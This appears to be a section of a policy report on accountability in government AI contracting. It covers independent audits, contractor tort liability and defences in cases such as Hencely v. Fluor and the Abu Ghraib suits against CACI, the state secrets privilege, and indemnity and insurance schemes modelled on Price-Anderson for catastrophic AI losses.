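There is good experimental evidence on this from pollution auditing. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India, to study 473 factories. Factories there hired private auditors to measure their pollution, and these auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For part of the sample, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed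 fee from a central fund, had a second team repeat some of the measurements, and later paid more for accurate work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself. Pollution is also far easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive, and a second team can't simply repeat a reading if nobody agrees on what to measure. But most of the changes would transfer to AI audits. The six companies could pay into a common fund, and a government body could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat a few of the tests.

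The pool of AI auditors would be small at first, and some auditors would have worked for the laboratories or hope to. Assigning them at random would sometimes give a company an auditor who knows little about its systems. That still seems better than letting each company pick the auditor it finds easiest to satisfy, especially on a government contract, where the government could pay the auditor directly and require each subcontractor to give the auditor access as a condition of the work.

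## When a contractor can be sued

An audit may show which firm caused an accident, but the people who were hurt usually have to sue for compensation. Whether a court will make a contractor pay is a separate question from whether the contractor deserves blame or has failed its customer.

Suppose the integrator in the earlier example installs a faulty update, the search tool wrongly labels a man a fugitive, and police injure him during the arrest. The integrator is legally liable if a court orders it to compensate him. It is morally to blame if it acted badly, whatever a court decides. It also answers to the agency, which may withhold payment or give the next contract to someone else. A firm can be responsible in one of these ways without being responsible in the others. For example, a firm that added a dangerous feature because the agency insisted may deserve some blame but owe the victim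 nothing.

The injured man normally cannot sue for breach of the integrator's contract because he is not a party to it. An outsider can enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give him that right, and courts rarely find that they did. The Fourth Circuit's *Hencely v. Fluor Corporation* (2024) recounts a case in which even a foreign government failed this test. The United Kingdom had to buy American computer chips through the US government because federal law prohibited a direct sale. When the chips proved unsatisfactory, a federal appeals court held that the United Kingdom could not enforce the US government's contract with the manufacturer. The injured man would have to rely on tort law, the mostly state-made law that compensates people for negligence and other wrongs.

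### Why victims sue the contractor

Nobody can sue the United States without its consent. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, Congress consented to suits over negligence by government employees, if a private person would be liable for the same conduct. But the exceptions cover much of what a military AI system might do:

- The government keeps its immunity for decisions that involve discretion, such as which helicopter design to buy.
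- It keeps its immunity for the combatant activities of the armed forces in wartime.
- Service members cannot sue over injuries that arise from their service, a limit the Supreme Court set in *Feres v. United States* (1950).

The Federal Tort Claims Act does not apply to contractors, according to the Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). The government therefore does not have to pay under the Act for a contractor's negligence, and a contractor cannot claim the Act's exceptions. The contractor may be the only party a wounded soldier can sue.

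### The defence of having followed instructions

Contractors have some protection from lawsuits when they follow government instructions. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a firm working under military orders built dikes on the Missouri River, and the work washed away part of a family's land. The Supreme Court held that the firm was not liable for doing what the government had validly authorised. This protection does not apply to a contractor that exceeds its authority.

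*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) created the government contractor defence for equipment. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash in training. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, but the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Court held that a manufacturer can defeat such a suit if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
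2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

The reasoning starts from the government's immunity from lawsuits over its choice of hatch design. If juries could make the manufacturer pay damages for that choice, manufacturers would have a reason to depart from the designs the government wanted.

The defence does not cover everything a contractor sells to the government. In the Court's example, the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only how much cooling it needs. The manufacturer can meet that requirement and still add a safety feature that state law demands, so the defence does not protect it if it leaves the feature out. The defence also generally fails when the government buys a stock model, or when the specifications do not mention the feature that caused the harm.

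A ruling in February 2026 made Yearsley less useful to contractors. Immigration detainees in Colorado had sued GEO Group, a private prison company, in 2014. According to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* (2026), they said the company made them prepare food, do laundry and run the library under threat of solitary confinement. GEO argued that the government had authorised and directed its policies. The trial judge disagreed, and GEO tried to appeal before trial. In the Supreme Court's *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Yearsley is a defence to liability, not an immunity from suit, so the company had to wait for a final judgment. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), the Court reasoned that sovereign immunity protects even unlawful conduct, whereas Yearsley covers only conduct the government lawfully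 authorised. A contractor that loses this argument early must now pay for the rest of the case before it can appeal, which probably makes settling more attractive.

### The bombing at Bagram

In 2016 Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan, worked at Bagram Airfield, then the largest American base in Afghanistan. On 12 November he walked towards the start of a Veterans Day race there with a bomb under his clothes. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted him, and Nayeb detonated the bomb, killing himself and five other people and wounding 17. Hencely suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries and is permanently disabled. The Army concluded that he had probably prevented a far greater tragedy.

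Fluor, an engineering company, provided services at the base, including laundry, food and vehicle maintenance. Its contract required it to hire Afghans whenever possible, because the Army wanted to strengthen the Afghan economy. Fluor hired a labour broker, which employed Nayeb. The Army decided who could enter the base. It knew that Nayeb had belonged to the Taliban but believed he had left, and it sponsored him for the job as a way to reintegrate a former insurgent.

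The Fourth Circuit and the Army's report describe failures on both sides:

| | Army | Fluor |
|---|---|---|
| Nayeb's past | Knew of his Taliban links and did not tell Fluor | Did not know |
| Warning signs | Interviewed him at least seven times and missed signs of coaching in March 2016; had intelligence the night before that an attack was imminent | Kept him on after he slept at work and left his post without permission |
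| His workplace | Required no escort there, and rejected Fluor's offer of extra escorts because of the cost | Left him alone for much of the night shift and lent him tools his job did not require |
| His journey to the gate | Required Fluor to keep him in constant view | Relied on another Afghan worker to sign him out |

Nayeb probably built the bomb at work, from explosives he smuggled in and materials he found on the base. On the morning of the attack, he told a colleague he would miss the bus to the gate because he had a class. A worker with escort duties vouched that everyone was on board, and Nayeb walked for 53 minutes without anyone stopping him.

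The Army's investigators named Fluor's complacency and lack of supervision as the main cause. The contract clearly required Fluor to oversee its own staff and its subcontractors, but the investigators found "a poor understanding by Fluor supervisors" of who among them was responsible for watching Nayeb.

The Army told Fluor that it had not met its obligations, but did not end the contract. Within weeks the Army also changed its own rules to require escorts for Afghan workers at all times, and it sent more than 1,000 of them home. Fluor has called the Army's report unreliable and incomplete. The trial judge, who had seen only a heavily redacted copy, declined to decide whether a jury could see the report.

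### The ruling in Hencely's favour

Hencely could not sue the Army, so he sued Fluor in South Carolina, where two of its subsidiaries are located. He argued that Fluor had negligently supervised Nayeb, lent him tools and kept him in the job. He lost in the trial court and in the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for South Carolina and nearby states. The Fourth Circuit held that a contractor cannot be sued under state law when its work is part of wartime combatant activities under the military's command, and that this applied even if Fluor had disobeyed the Army.

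On 22 April 2026 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, six to three. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that federal law does not block a suit over conduct that the government neither ordered nor authorised. No statute barred Hencely's claims, and the wartime exception in the Tort Claims Act protects the military's own decisions. Boyle protects a contractor that the government told "to do the very thing" at issue. The Army had told Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to let Nayeb walk around alone, so the contract was more like the one for the air conditioner than the one for the helicopter.

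Thomas added that Fluor should have expected this. Congress has expressly protected some contractors, including those that carried out atomic weapons tests, but not firms that run military bases. The Defense Department also warned contractors in 2008 that they remained accountable for negligence by their employees and subcontractors.

The Court did not find Fluor negligent. It assumed, as the lower court had, that Fluor broke its instructions, and sent the case back. The Fourth Circuit does not appear to have ruled again as of early December 2026. The Supreme Court's decision also overrides similar protections that appeals courts in Washington and Philadelphia had given contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026). Congress could restore the wider protection by statute.

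### The dissent

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh, started from the Constitution's grant of war powers. Only Congress and the President may wage war, and the Constitution expressly bars the states from doing so except in emergencies such as invasion. The majority accepted that these federal powers are broad.

Alito next argued that the Constitution's structure can displace state law even when no statute does. In 1819, for instance, the Court stopped Maryland from taxing the national bank, although no federal law expressly prohibited it. Thomas replied that war powers have never barred every suit over wartime conduct. In 1804 the Court held a naval captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had acted on orders, because the orders exceeded the law. Alito answered that his objection was to applying state law, which the old cases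 did not do.

Alito then needed to show in his dissent that this suit would interfere with the war effort. He expected Fluor to blame the Army for letting a former Taliban member onto the base. Lawyers could then demand security documents and cross-examine commanders, and a jury might judge the Army's strategy. He also warned that contractors would start weighing orders in the field against what a jury might say years later. If he is right about these effects, and war belongs to the federal government alone, state law must give way.

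The Fourth Circuit had been less worried about a trial, even though it ruled for Fluor. South Carolina juries cannot assign a share of the fault to a party immune from suit. A jury could therefore decide whether an Army decision caused the bombing without deciding whether the decision was reasonable. Alito thought the Army's judgement would come up anyway, for example when Fluor argued against punitive damages.

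He is probably right that a trial would examine the Army's choices. But that is a weak reason to protect Fluor from a suit for breaking the Army's own escort rule, since such a suit would uphold the Army's decision. His argument is stronger for Nayeb's unsupervised night shifts, because the Army had refused to pay for more escorts.

Alito also pointed out that South Carolina law might unfairly make Fluor pay all of Hencely's compensatory damages even if the Army shared the fault. That would give contractors a strong incentive to be careful, as Holmström's work on shared losses suggests, but it would also make Fluor pay for risks that only the Army knew about.

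### Who controlled the interrogators at Abu Ghraib

The rule in *Hencely* depends on whose decision caused the harm, which can be hard to establish when contractors and soldiers work side by side. In 2003 the US military was short of interrogators at Abu Ghraib, a prison in occupied Iraq. It hired more from CACI, a Virginia company, through a contract that an Interior Department official in Arizona had issued. Soldiers and contractors abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib, and in 2008 Iraqis who had been held there sued CACI.

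The plaintiffs claimed that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning. They did not accuse CACI's staff of personally abusing them. CACI replied with the borrowed-servant defence, under which a firm that lends its workers to another organisation is not liable for what they do under that organisation's control.

According to the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), evidence at trial suggested that the military did not adequately supervise CACI's staff, even though the contract, the organisation charts and an Army memorandum all placed the interrogators under military command. Some of CACI's staff gave instructions to military police. CACI's site manager watched interrogations and said he would have stopped any physical abuse he saw. Reports of abuse reached the company's Virginia headquarters in October 2003,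 but the company did not intervene.

During deliberations the jurors asked whether control meant "full control or some control". The judge told them to decide whether the Army alone, or both the Army and CACI, had the power to control the interrogation work. In November 2024 the jurors found CACI liable for conspiracy and awarded three men $14 million each.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the $42 million verdict in March 2026 by two votes to one. CACI could not rely on Yearsley because it had not shown that the government authorised the specific conduct. Showing that the conduct fell within the general kind of work the government had hired CACI to do was not enough. The court also ruled that CACI could not recover the money from the United States, which was immune.

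The verdict stood for another five months. The detainees' only remaining claims were under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in American courts over certain violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case, *Cisco Systems v. Doe*, that courts may not create new claims under that statute. The detainees argued that their case resembled piracy, one of the few claims the statute may still allow. On 28 August the Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in a second ruling, *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology* (2026), withdrew its March opinion and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

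The reversal was unrelated to control, and no court overturned the jury's view that CACI shared control of its interrogators. But the March opinion is no longer binding law. The timing was unlucky for the detainees, who had dropped their state tort claims years earlier, when appeals courts were hostile to such claims. Then, within about nine weeks in 2026, the Supreme Court made state-law suits against military contractors easier and closed off the statute the detainees were relying on.

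The case is a warning that an organisation chart may not determine who is responsible under an AI contract. If an OpenAI engineer working inside a military command began recommending how to act on the model's output, a court might consider what the engineer did and who could have stopped it, as the jury did with CACI.

### When secrecy ends a lawsuit

Even a strong claim may fail if the evidence is secret. Under the state secrets privilege, the government can keep information out of court when disclosure would endanger national security. Sometimes the trial continues without the evidence, but the court can also dismiss the case, even if the victim's allegations are true.

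The Fourth Circuit dismissed *El-Masri v. United States* (2007), a suit over alleged torture by the CIA. The defendants could have argued that the mistreatment never happened, that they were not involved, or that they were not legally responsible. Each defense would have required them to reveal how the agency gathers intelligence, so they could not have had a fair trial.

In the Abu Ghraib lawsuit against the contractor CACI, the government withheld the interrogators' names and many of the records. Interrogators testified by telephone under false names, and CACI complained that jurors could not see their faces. The Fourth Circuit accepted that these restrictions had hurt CACI, but it let the verdict stand because CACI had still been able to present its defences.

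Secrecy could be a larger obstacle in a case about a model on a classified network. The victim would need the logs to show what the model did, and the laboratory would need the specifications to prove that it had followed them. If both are secret, a court may decide that it cannot hold a fair trial. The government decides whether to claim the state secrets privilege, so it can influence the outcome of a suit in which it is not a defendant, though it does not use this power lightly. Judges can sometimes proceed without the secret evidence, and an agency could make that easier by keeping an unclassified version of the safety requirements.

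### Three invented AI cases

Suppose a fault comes from the agency's own specification, which requires the search tool to name its best match for a suspect every time an analyst enters a description, and never to answer that it is unsure. The laboratory builds this and warns that some matches will be wrong. Police injure an innocent man after a bad match, and he sues the laboratory.

The laboratory would have a good defence under Boyle, because the agency approved the feature that caused the harm, the model conformed to the specification and the laboratory gave a warning. It could lose the defence if its own tests had shown far more errors with Arabic names and it had not told the agency. If the disputed request for a model with fewer refusals had reached a signed contract, it might have given a supplier similar protection.

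The defence suits deliberate features, such as a hatch, better than accidental faults, because nobody can write a specification that fixes everything a trained model will do. If mislabelled training data caused the bad match, and the specification did not mention that data, the laboratory would be in the same position as the air-conditioner manufacturer. An ordinary commercial model would get even less protection, because it is a stock product. It is also uncertain whether courts would treat a model that a laboratory runs on its own computers as equipment or as a service. If it is a service, the laboratory would probably rely on Yearsley, which also protects only what the government authorised.

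If the laboratory's defence succeeds, the man may get nothing. He could try to sue the agency, but a court would probably treat the design as a discretionary choice.

**Broken security terms.** Suppose the contract requires the laboratory to encrypt analysts' queries, but the laboratory fails to, and thieves steal the personal details of 10,000 people named in them. Some of these people sue. The laboratory cannot blame the government, which told it to encrypt the queries. KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out federal background investigations, tried a similar argument after background-investigation records were stolen, claiming to share the government's immunity. As the Fourth Circuit noted in its March opinion, an appeals court rejected the claim in 2019 because nobody in government had directed KeyPoint to build a system with security flaws.

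The people whose data was stolen would still have to prove that the laboratory owed them a duty of care and that the theft harmed them. The laboratory's failure to provide the promised encryption would help show carelessness, even though they normally cannot sue over the broken promise. The harm would be harder to trace if the thieves took model weights and used them a year later to attack a hospital. The hospital would have to show that the attackers used the stolen copy and that the laboratory should have foreseen such an attack.

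In the last case, a system recommends routes for military supply trucks. The laboratory supplies it with a check that stops the model from recommending roads that lack recent safety data. The integrator finds that the check slows the system and switches the check off without asking anyone. The contract requires the system to produce a route within ten seconds but has no term covering the check. A truck hits a washed-out bridge and injures a civilian driver.

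The integrator's position is weak. The government asked for speed and left the method to the integrator, which could have met the time limit some other way or asked for more time. The laboratory would argue that its product was safe when delivered.

The answer could change if an Army captain had told the integrator's engineer to switch the check off. The integrator would say it was following an order, and the driver would ask whether the captain had the authority to give it, because Yearsley protects only conduct that the government validly authorised. A message from the captain would help the integrator, but written approval from the official in charge of the contract would help much more.

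### Do the rules reward vague instructions or precise ones?

For a contractor, the effect of a precise instruction depends on what it says.

| Instruction | If the customer claims breach | If a victim sues |
|---|---|---|
| A precise order to include a risky feature, which the contractor follows | Contractor has complied | Contractor is probably protected |
| A precise safety duty, which the contractor breaks | Contractor is in breach | Contractor is not protected |
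| A request for a result, with the method left open | Breach is hard to prove if the result arrives | Contractor is not protected |

A vague contract can help a firm in a dispute with its customer, but it offers little protection if a victim sues. This gives the firm a reason to take care, or to ask the government for clearer instructions. Many AI contracts don't specify the method, so government work may protect suppliers less than they expect.

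A cautious supplier will want officials to approve its riskiest design choices in writing. This is good for safety if the officials understand what they are approving, since someone outside the firm has considered the danger, but bad if they sign a long document that the supplier wrote and they cannot assess. Boyle requires the government to approve the specifications, but not to write them. Once officials have approved them, much of the risk moves from the supplier to the victim, because the government is usually immune as well.

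The duty to warn covers only known dangers, so a laboratory that barely looks for dangers has less to report. The proposed reporting deadlines have the same weakness. An agency can correct for it by specifying the tests as well as the product. A laboratory that barely looks could also still lose its defence for other reasons.

At Bagram, Fluor had offered to provide more escorts, and the Army turned it down. That offer may be Fluor's best answer to the claim that it should have watched Nayeb at his workplace, though it does not excuse Fluor for breaking the rules that did apply. A contractor that thinks a system needs another safeguard also has good reason to propose it in writing, with a price, so that there is a record of who made the decision if the agency refuses.

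## Who pays for a large accident

Winning a lawsuit does little for victims if the losing firm cannot pay. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a firm has too little reason to prevent harm it could never fully pay for.

### What a precaution is worth to a firm that can go bankrupt

Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 billion of harm, and spending $20 million a year on safety would cut the chance to 0.5%. The spending would prevent an average of $50 million of harm a year, well over what it costs. But a firm with $1 billion in assets can lose only $1 billion, however large the accident, so the spending would save the firm an average of just $5 million a year, less than it costs.

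| Assets of the firm | Yearly value of the precaution to the firm | Does it spend the $20 million? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $50 million | Yes |
| $4 billion | $20 million | It breaks even |
| $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| $50 million (a small subcontractor) | $250,000 | No |

Such a firm will also take work that it should refuse. Without the precaution, the accident risk costs society $100 million a year but costs the $1 billion firm only $10 million, so a contract with a $30 million profit would look attractive to the firm.

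These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. The $20 million precaution would then remove all of the firm's liability instead of half, and a firm with $2 billion in assets would break even on it. This holds only if a court would treat the precaution as part of proper care, which is hard to predict for a new technology.

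Prime contractors often try to shift liability to their subcontractors. An integrator might require a testing firm with $50 million to bear every loss that its work causes. If the law holds only the testing firm liable, the victims of a $10 billion accident recover half a cent for each dollar they lost, and nobody has enough reason to pay for precautions. If the integrator is liable too, it has a reason to pay for them itself. Shavell suggested extending liability to other parties that have assets and can control the firm causing the risk. Without the requirement of control, a rich prime contractor that cannot inspect its second-tier cloud host could have to pay for a failure it could not prevent.

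The government could admit only firms with enough assets to pay for a large accident, but Shavell objected that such a rule excludes firms that could afford the average yearly loss but not the worst case. Many specialist AI testing firms would probably fall into that group. The government could also order firms to take specific precautions, if officials know which ones are needed.

Frontier laboratories are better able to pay than most of their suppliers. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability, about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, but many start-ups could not. The survival of OpenAI and Anthropic depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster, though both companies have grown a great deal since then.

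### Four ways the government has stepped in

Congress has four times changed who pays when a contractor's dangerous work goes wrong.

| Device | Who pays the victims | Does it protect a second-tier subcontractor? |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 85-804 | Insurers first, then the government | Only if an official approves |
| SAFETY Act | The seller and its insurer, up to a cap | Yes, against suits over the seller's product |
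| Price-Anderson Act, for Energy Department work | The Department | Yes, automatically |
| Atomic Testing Liability Act | The government, if it is liable at all | The law covers test contractors, with no insurance or cap |

### Public Law 85-804

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the President and certain agencies promise to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous or nuclear risks in national defence work. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's standard clause, *Indemnification Under Public Law 85-804* (1984), sets out the terms. It covers claims by outsiders and the contractor's employees for death, injury and damaged property. It also covers the contractor's own property, but not its lost profits.

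The contract has to define the risk. If an agency defined it as the theft of model weights, the indemnity would cover an attack by the thieves but not an accident in which the model malfunctioned. Insurance pays first, and the contractor pays the deductible. If the contractor's insurance coverage shrinks after the official approves the clause, the government does not cover the difference. The head of the agency must also find each payment just and reasonable.

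The prime contractor may extend its indemnity to subcontractors only with the contracting officer's prior written approval, and the officer can also approve indemnity for subcontractors at lower tiers. NASA's rule, *Subcontractor indemnification requests*, requires each request to go up through every tier to the prime contractor, which forwards the request to the contracting officer only if it agrees. A cloud host at the second tier would therefore depend on the two firms above it as well as the contracting officer.

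For defence research, officials must first use a separate indemnity statute. They may use Public Law 85-804 only for work that the other statute cannot cover, according to *Indemnification under contracts involving both research and development and other work* (2008), a Defense Department rule.

An indemnified contractor has little financial reason to take care. If its senior managers commit wilful misconduct, it loses cover for its own property and for claims by the government. It keeps its cover for outsiders' claims, which is good for victims but means that even a reckless firm may not have to pay those claims itself. Its main remaining incentives to be careful are the deductible, its reputation and the hope of future contracts.

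There seems to be no public total of what the government has paid under the law. The law was nearly tested after a jury in 2012 awarded about $85 million to Oregon National Guard soldiers who blamed the contractor KBR for exposing them to a toxic chemical at an Iraqi water plant. KBR had an indemnity and argued that the government should pay, but an appeals court threw out the award in 2015 because the Oregon court lacked jurisdiction over KBR.

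### The SAFETY Act

Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to encourage firms to sell anti-terrorism technology. A seller applies to the Department of Homeland Security, which can grant two levels of protection. Designation caps the seller's liability for a terrorist attack at the amount of insurance the Department tells it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. Certification adds a presumption that the government contractor defence applies. Victims can overcome the presumption only by proving fraud or wilful misconduct in what the seller told the Department.

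Victims can sue only the seller, not its suppliers or customers. No public fund covers losses above the cap, so victims bear them. The cap limits what the seller can lose, much as bankruptcy does in Shavell's argument. With a $100 million cap, the $20 million precaution would be worth $500,000 a year to the seller. The application partly makes up for this weaker incentive, because the seller has to show the Department that its product is safe and effective, and the protection expires after some years.

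No court appears to have applied the cap to a victim's claim. After the 2017 mass shooting at a Las Vegas concert, the hotel company MGM claimed protection because its security contractor held a certification. MGM agreed to pay up to $800 million before any court decided whether it was protected.

A model that screens airport baggage might qualify for the Act's liability limits, but those limits apply only after an act of terrorism, so they would not cover an accident the model caused.

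### Price-Anderson

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up one system for commercial reactors and another for the Energy Department's contractors. The second is the closer model for government AI. According to the Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023), it covers anyone legally liable for a nuclear accident arising from the Department's contract work in the United States. That includes suppliers, subcontractors at every tier and even parties with no connection to the work. An example Congress considered in 1957 was an airline whose badly maintained plane crashes into a reactor.

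The cover applies even if the firm acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and even if nobody put a clause for it in the contract. The 2018 limit was about $13.7 billion for one accident, and the limit rises with inflation every five years.

The Department makes all payments, so victims do not have to work out which of a dozen firms has the money. Federal courts can combine the cases. If an accident causes substantial damage outside the site, the firms also give up the defence that they were not at fault. If losses exceed the limit, the President must send Congress a plan for full compensation within 90 days, but Congress still has to provide the money.

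Since the contractor does not pay for the accident, the law penalizes violations of safety rules, even when nobody gets hurt. The Department can fine contractors, subcontractors and suppliers, although a non-profit's fines cannot exceed its contract fees for the year. Employees and directors can face criminal penalties for knowing and wilful violations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2018).

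Penalties can replace liability only if they are large or inspections are frequent. If inspectors catch half of the firms that skip the $20 million precaution, the fine must exceed $40 million for skipping it to cost more, on average, than taking it. The calculation changes when the Department reimburses a contractor's costs, as it often does. The contractor then saves little by skipping the precaution, but the Department has to agree to fund it.

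In 1998 the Department of Energy's *Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* recorded no significant payments so far. The 2023 report describes three notable cases since then:

- Landowners near the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado, who said that plutonium had contaminated their property, settled for $375 million.
- Several thousand people blamed emissions from the Hanford site in Washington State for their illnesses. A jury awarded about $545,000 to two of the six plaintiffs in a test trial, and most of the other claims ended in dismissal or settlement.
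- In 2019 a subcontractor working for the operator of Los Alamos National Laboratory broke open a sealed caesium source at the University of Washington. The accident cost about $150 million, including cleaning and rebuilding, and more than 200 people had to move out of their workplace.

The caesium case is the best evidence that the scheme works below the prime contractor. It also shows how expensive a small accident can be.

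The Department of Energy argues that it costs less to pay claims itself than to buy insurance. In 1998 insurers estimated that they could offer at most $200 million of cover, for premiums of $500,000 to $2 million a year per contractor. Insuring 60 prime contractors would have cost $30 million to $120 million a year and covered about 2% of the Act's limit at the time. Critics told the Department that the Act is a subsidy, and that its limit looks small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that the Fukushima disaster cost Japan. Congress has since extended the Act to 2065.

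### Atomic tests

Congress gave the firms that ran atomic weapons tests even more protection. Under the Atomic Testing Liability Act, a person who blames a test contractor for a radiation injury must sue the United States instead. The law treats the contractor's staff as federal employees for this purpose. The Congressional Research Service mentions the testing law as a model Congress could use to undo *Hencely*.

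Having the government replace the contractor as defendant would serve victims poorly unless Congress also barred the government from using its own immunity for decisions that involve discretion. In 1987 a federal appeals court dismissed a large group of test cases because of that immunity. The victims had lost the right to sue the contractor and received nothing in exchange.

Compensation came from a separate law in 1990, when Congress set up fixed payments for people with certain illnesses, initially $50,000 for those who had lived downwind of the tests and more for some workers. By 2024 the programme had paid out more than $2.5 billion. Claimants did not have to prove that anyone was careless, but most had waited decades. Neither the lawsuits nor the later fund gave the test contractors a financial reason to be careful during the tests.

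### Caps and indemnities between firms

Firms also divide losses among themselves. In a mutual indemnity, common in offshore oil work, each firm pays for injuries to its own staff and damage to its own property, whoever was at fault. This avoids lawsuits between firms and saves them from insuring the same equipment twice. However, a careless firm does not pay for the damage it does to the others, which is a version of Holmström's problem of shared losses.

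Sellers of cloud services and models usually cap their liability, often at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Suppose an integrator pays a laboratory $2 million a year, and a fault in the model leads to $100 million in claims against the integrator. The integrator can recover at most $2 million. If the laboratory faced no other liability for a $10 billion accident, the $20 million precaution would be worth $10,000 a year to it. A cap can therefore weaken a rich firm's incentive to prevent accidents more than a lack of assets would.

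Some contracts for AI services also require the supplier to cover customers' losses, but mainly for limited risks such as copyright claims. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) finds such narrow promises in the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud, and explains that a model's supplier will not accept open-ended liability for what its customers might build.

Contract terms between the laboratory and the integrator do not bind outsiders. Someone the model injures can still sue the laboratory for negligence and claim more than any cap in those terms. A federal agency normally cannot accept a supplier's standard demand for an unlimited indemnity, because the Anti-Deficiency Act forbids agencies to commit money that Congress has not provided. The Price-Anderson nuclear indemnity needed an express exemption from that law.

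### Insurers start to exclude AI

Ordinary business insurance may be enough for small accidents. Trout reports that insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover the kinds of AI losses seen by 2025, such as a chatbot's false statement. Few policies mentioned AI, but courts tend to read unclear wording in the customer's favour.

Insurers have been stating more clearly which uses of AI they won't cover. In 2025 W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for some kinds of business policy that applies to almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard terms for many insurers, released generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, for use from January 2026. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four public policy measures to build up the AI insurance market.

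Insurers have good reason to worry about AI because a fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas a fire usually damages one customer's building. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that insurers will lower their coverage limits for such events, and that a government backstop is unlikely until a large AI loss has occurred.

Large accidents were mostly uninsured even before the new exclusions. According to Trout, existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which are among the most likely disasters for a military AI system. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in its filing to go public that insurers might lack the capacity to cover large-scale harm, Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*.

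### The case for a nuclear-style scheme

By October 2026 the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects this to cause conflicts over who pays. Several researchers had already proposed settling that question the way the nuclear power industry does. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), for example, calls nuclear power the most direct parallel among the industries it examines.

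The most developed proposal comes from Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*. It would apply to events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and has four parts:

1. The developer of the model pays whether or not it was careless.
2. Nobody else is liable, which reduces litigation and lets insurers concentrate their money on one firm.
3. The law caps the developer's liability, so that premiums stay affordable. Trout doubts that a cap far above about $200 billion would make developers any more careful.
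4. The developer must carry insurance.

Trout expects insurers to act partly as regulators. Nuclear insurers employ engineers who inspect plants, and they base premiums partly on the results. Reactor owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once showed a company's board a series of unheeded warnings, which led to the chief executive's dismissal.

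Trout's proposal would make only one party liable, unlike American nuclear law. Under the Price-Anderson Act, a careless supplier is still legally liable, but someone else pays. In an AI supply chain, Trout's rule would prevent victims from bringing any claim against an integrator that switched off the laboratory's safety check. The rule could work if the laboratory or the government could still fine the integrator or recover money from it.

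Trout, by then at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, changed part of the argument in the 2025 article. Trout found that the biggest developers could probably pay $20 billion, and now gives more weight to other causes of carelessness, such as the race for customers and founders' overconfidence. The article recommends requiring only a few leading developers to insure, for perhaps $2 billion or more each, and only against catastrophes. A developer could not use an insurer that it owns outright. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also favours an insurer owned jointly by the developers, which would enforce standards and review incidents because its members' money would be at stake.

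A joint fund would be harder to run for AI than for nuclear power. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the commercial reactor scheme as having three layers: about $500 million of ordinary insurance, then about $13 billion from the industry, then the government. Reactor owners pay the second layer after an accident, in instalments of up to $24.7 million a year for each of 95 reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Split evenly, $13 billion is about $137 million per reactor. If five AI developers split the same amount, each would owe $2.6 billion. The third layer is also less certain than it sounds, because the Act requires Congress to approve any payment above the limit and does not say where the money would come from.

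### Setting a price without an accident record

Insurers normally set premiums from past losses, but frontier AI has not yet caused a catastrophe. A fair yearly premium on a $2 billion policy would be $2 million if the yearly chance of a full payout is 0.1%, and $40 million if it is 2%. Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the insured sum for cover of up to a few hundred million dollars. Trout doubts they would willingly offer much more than $500 million.

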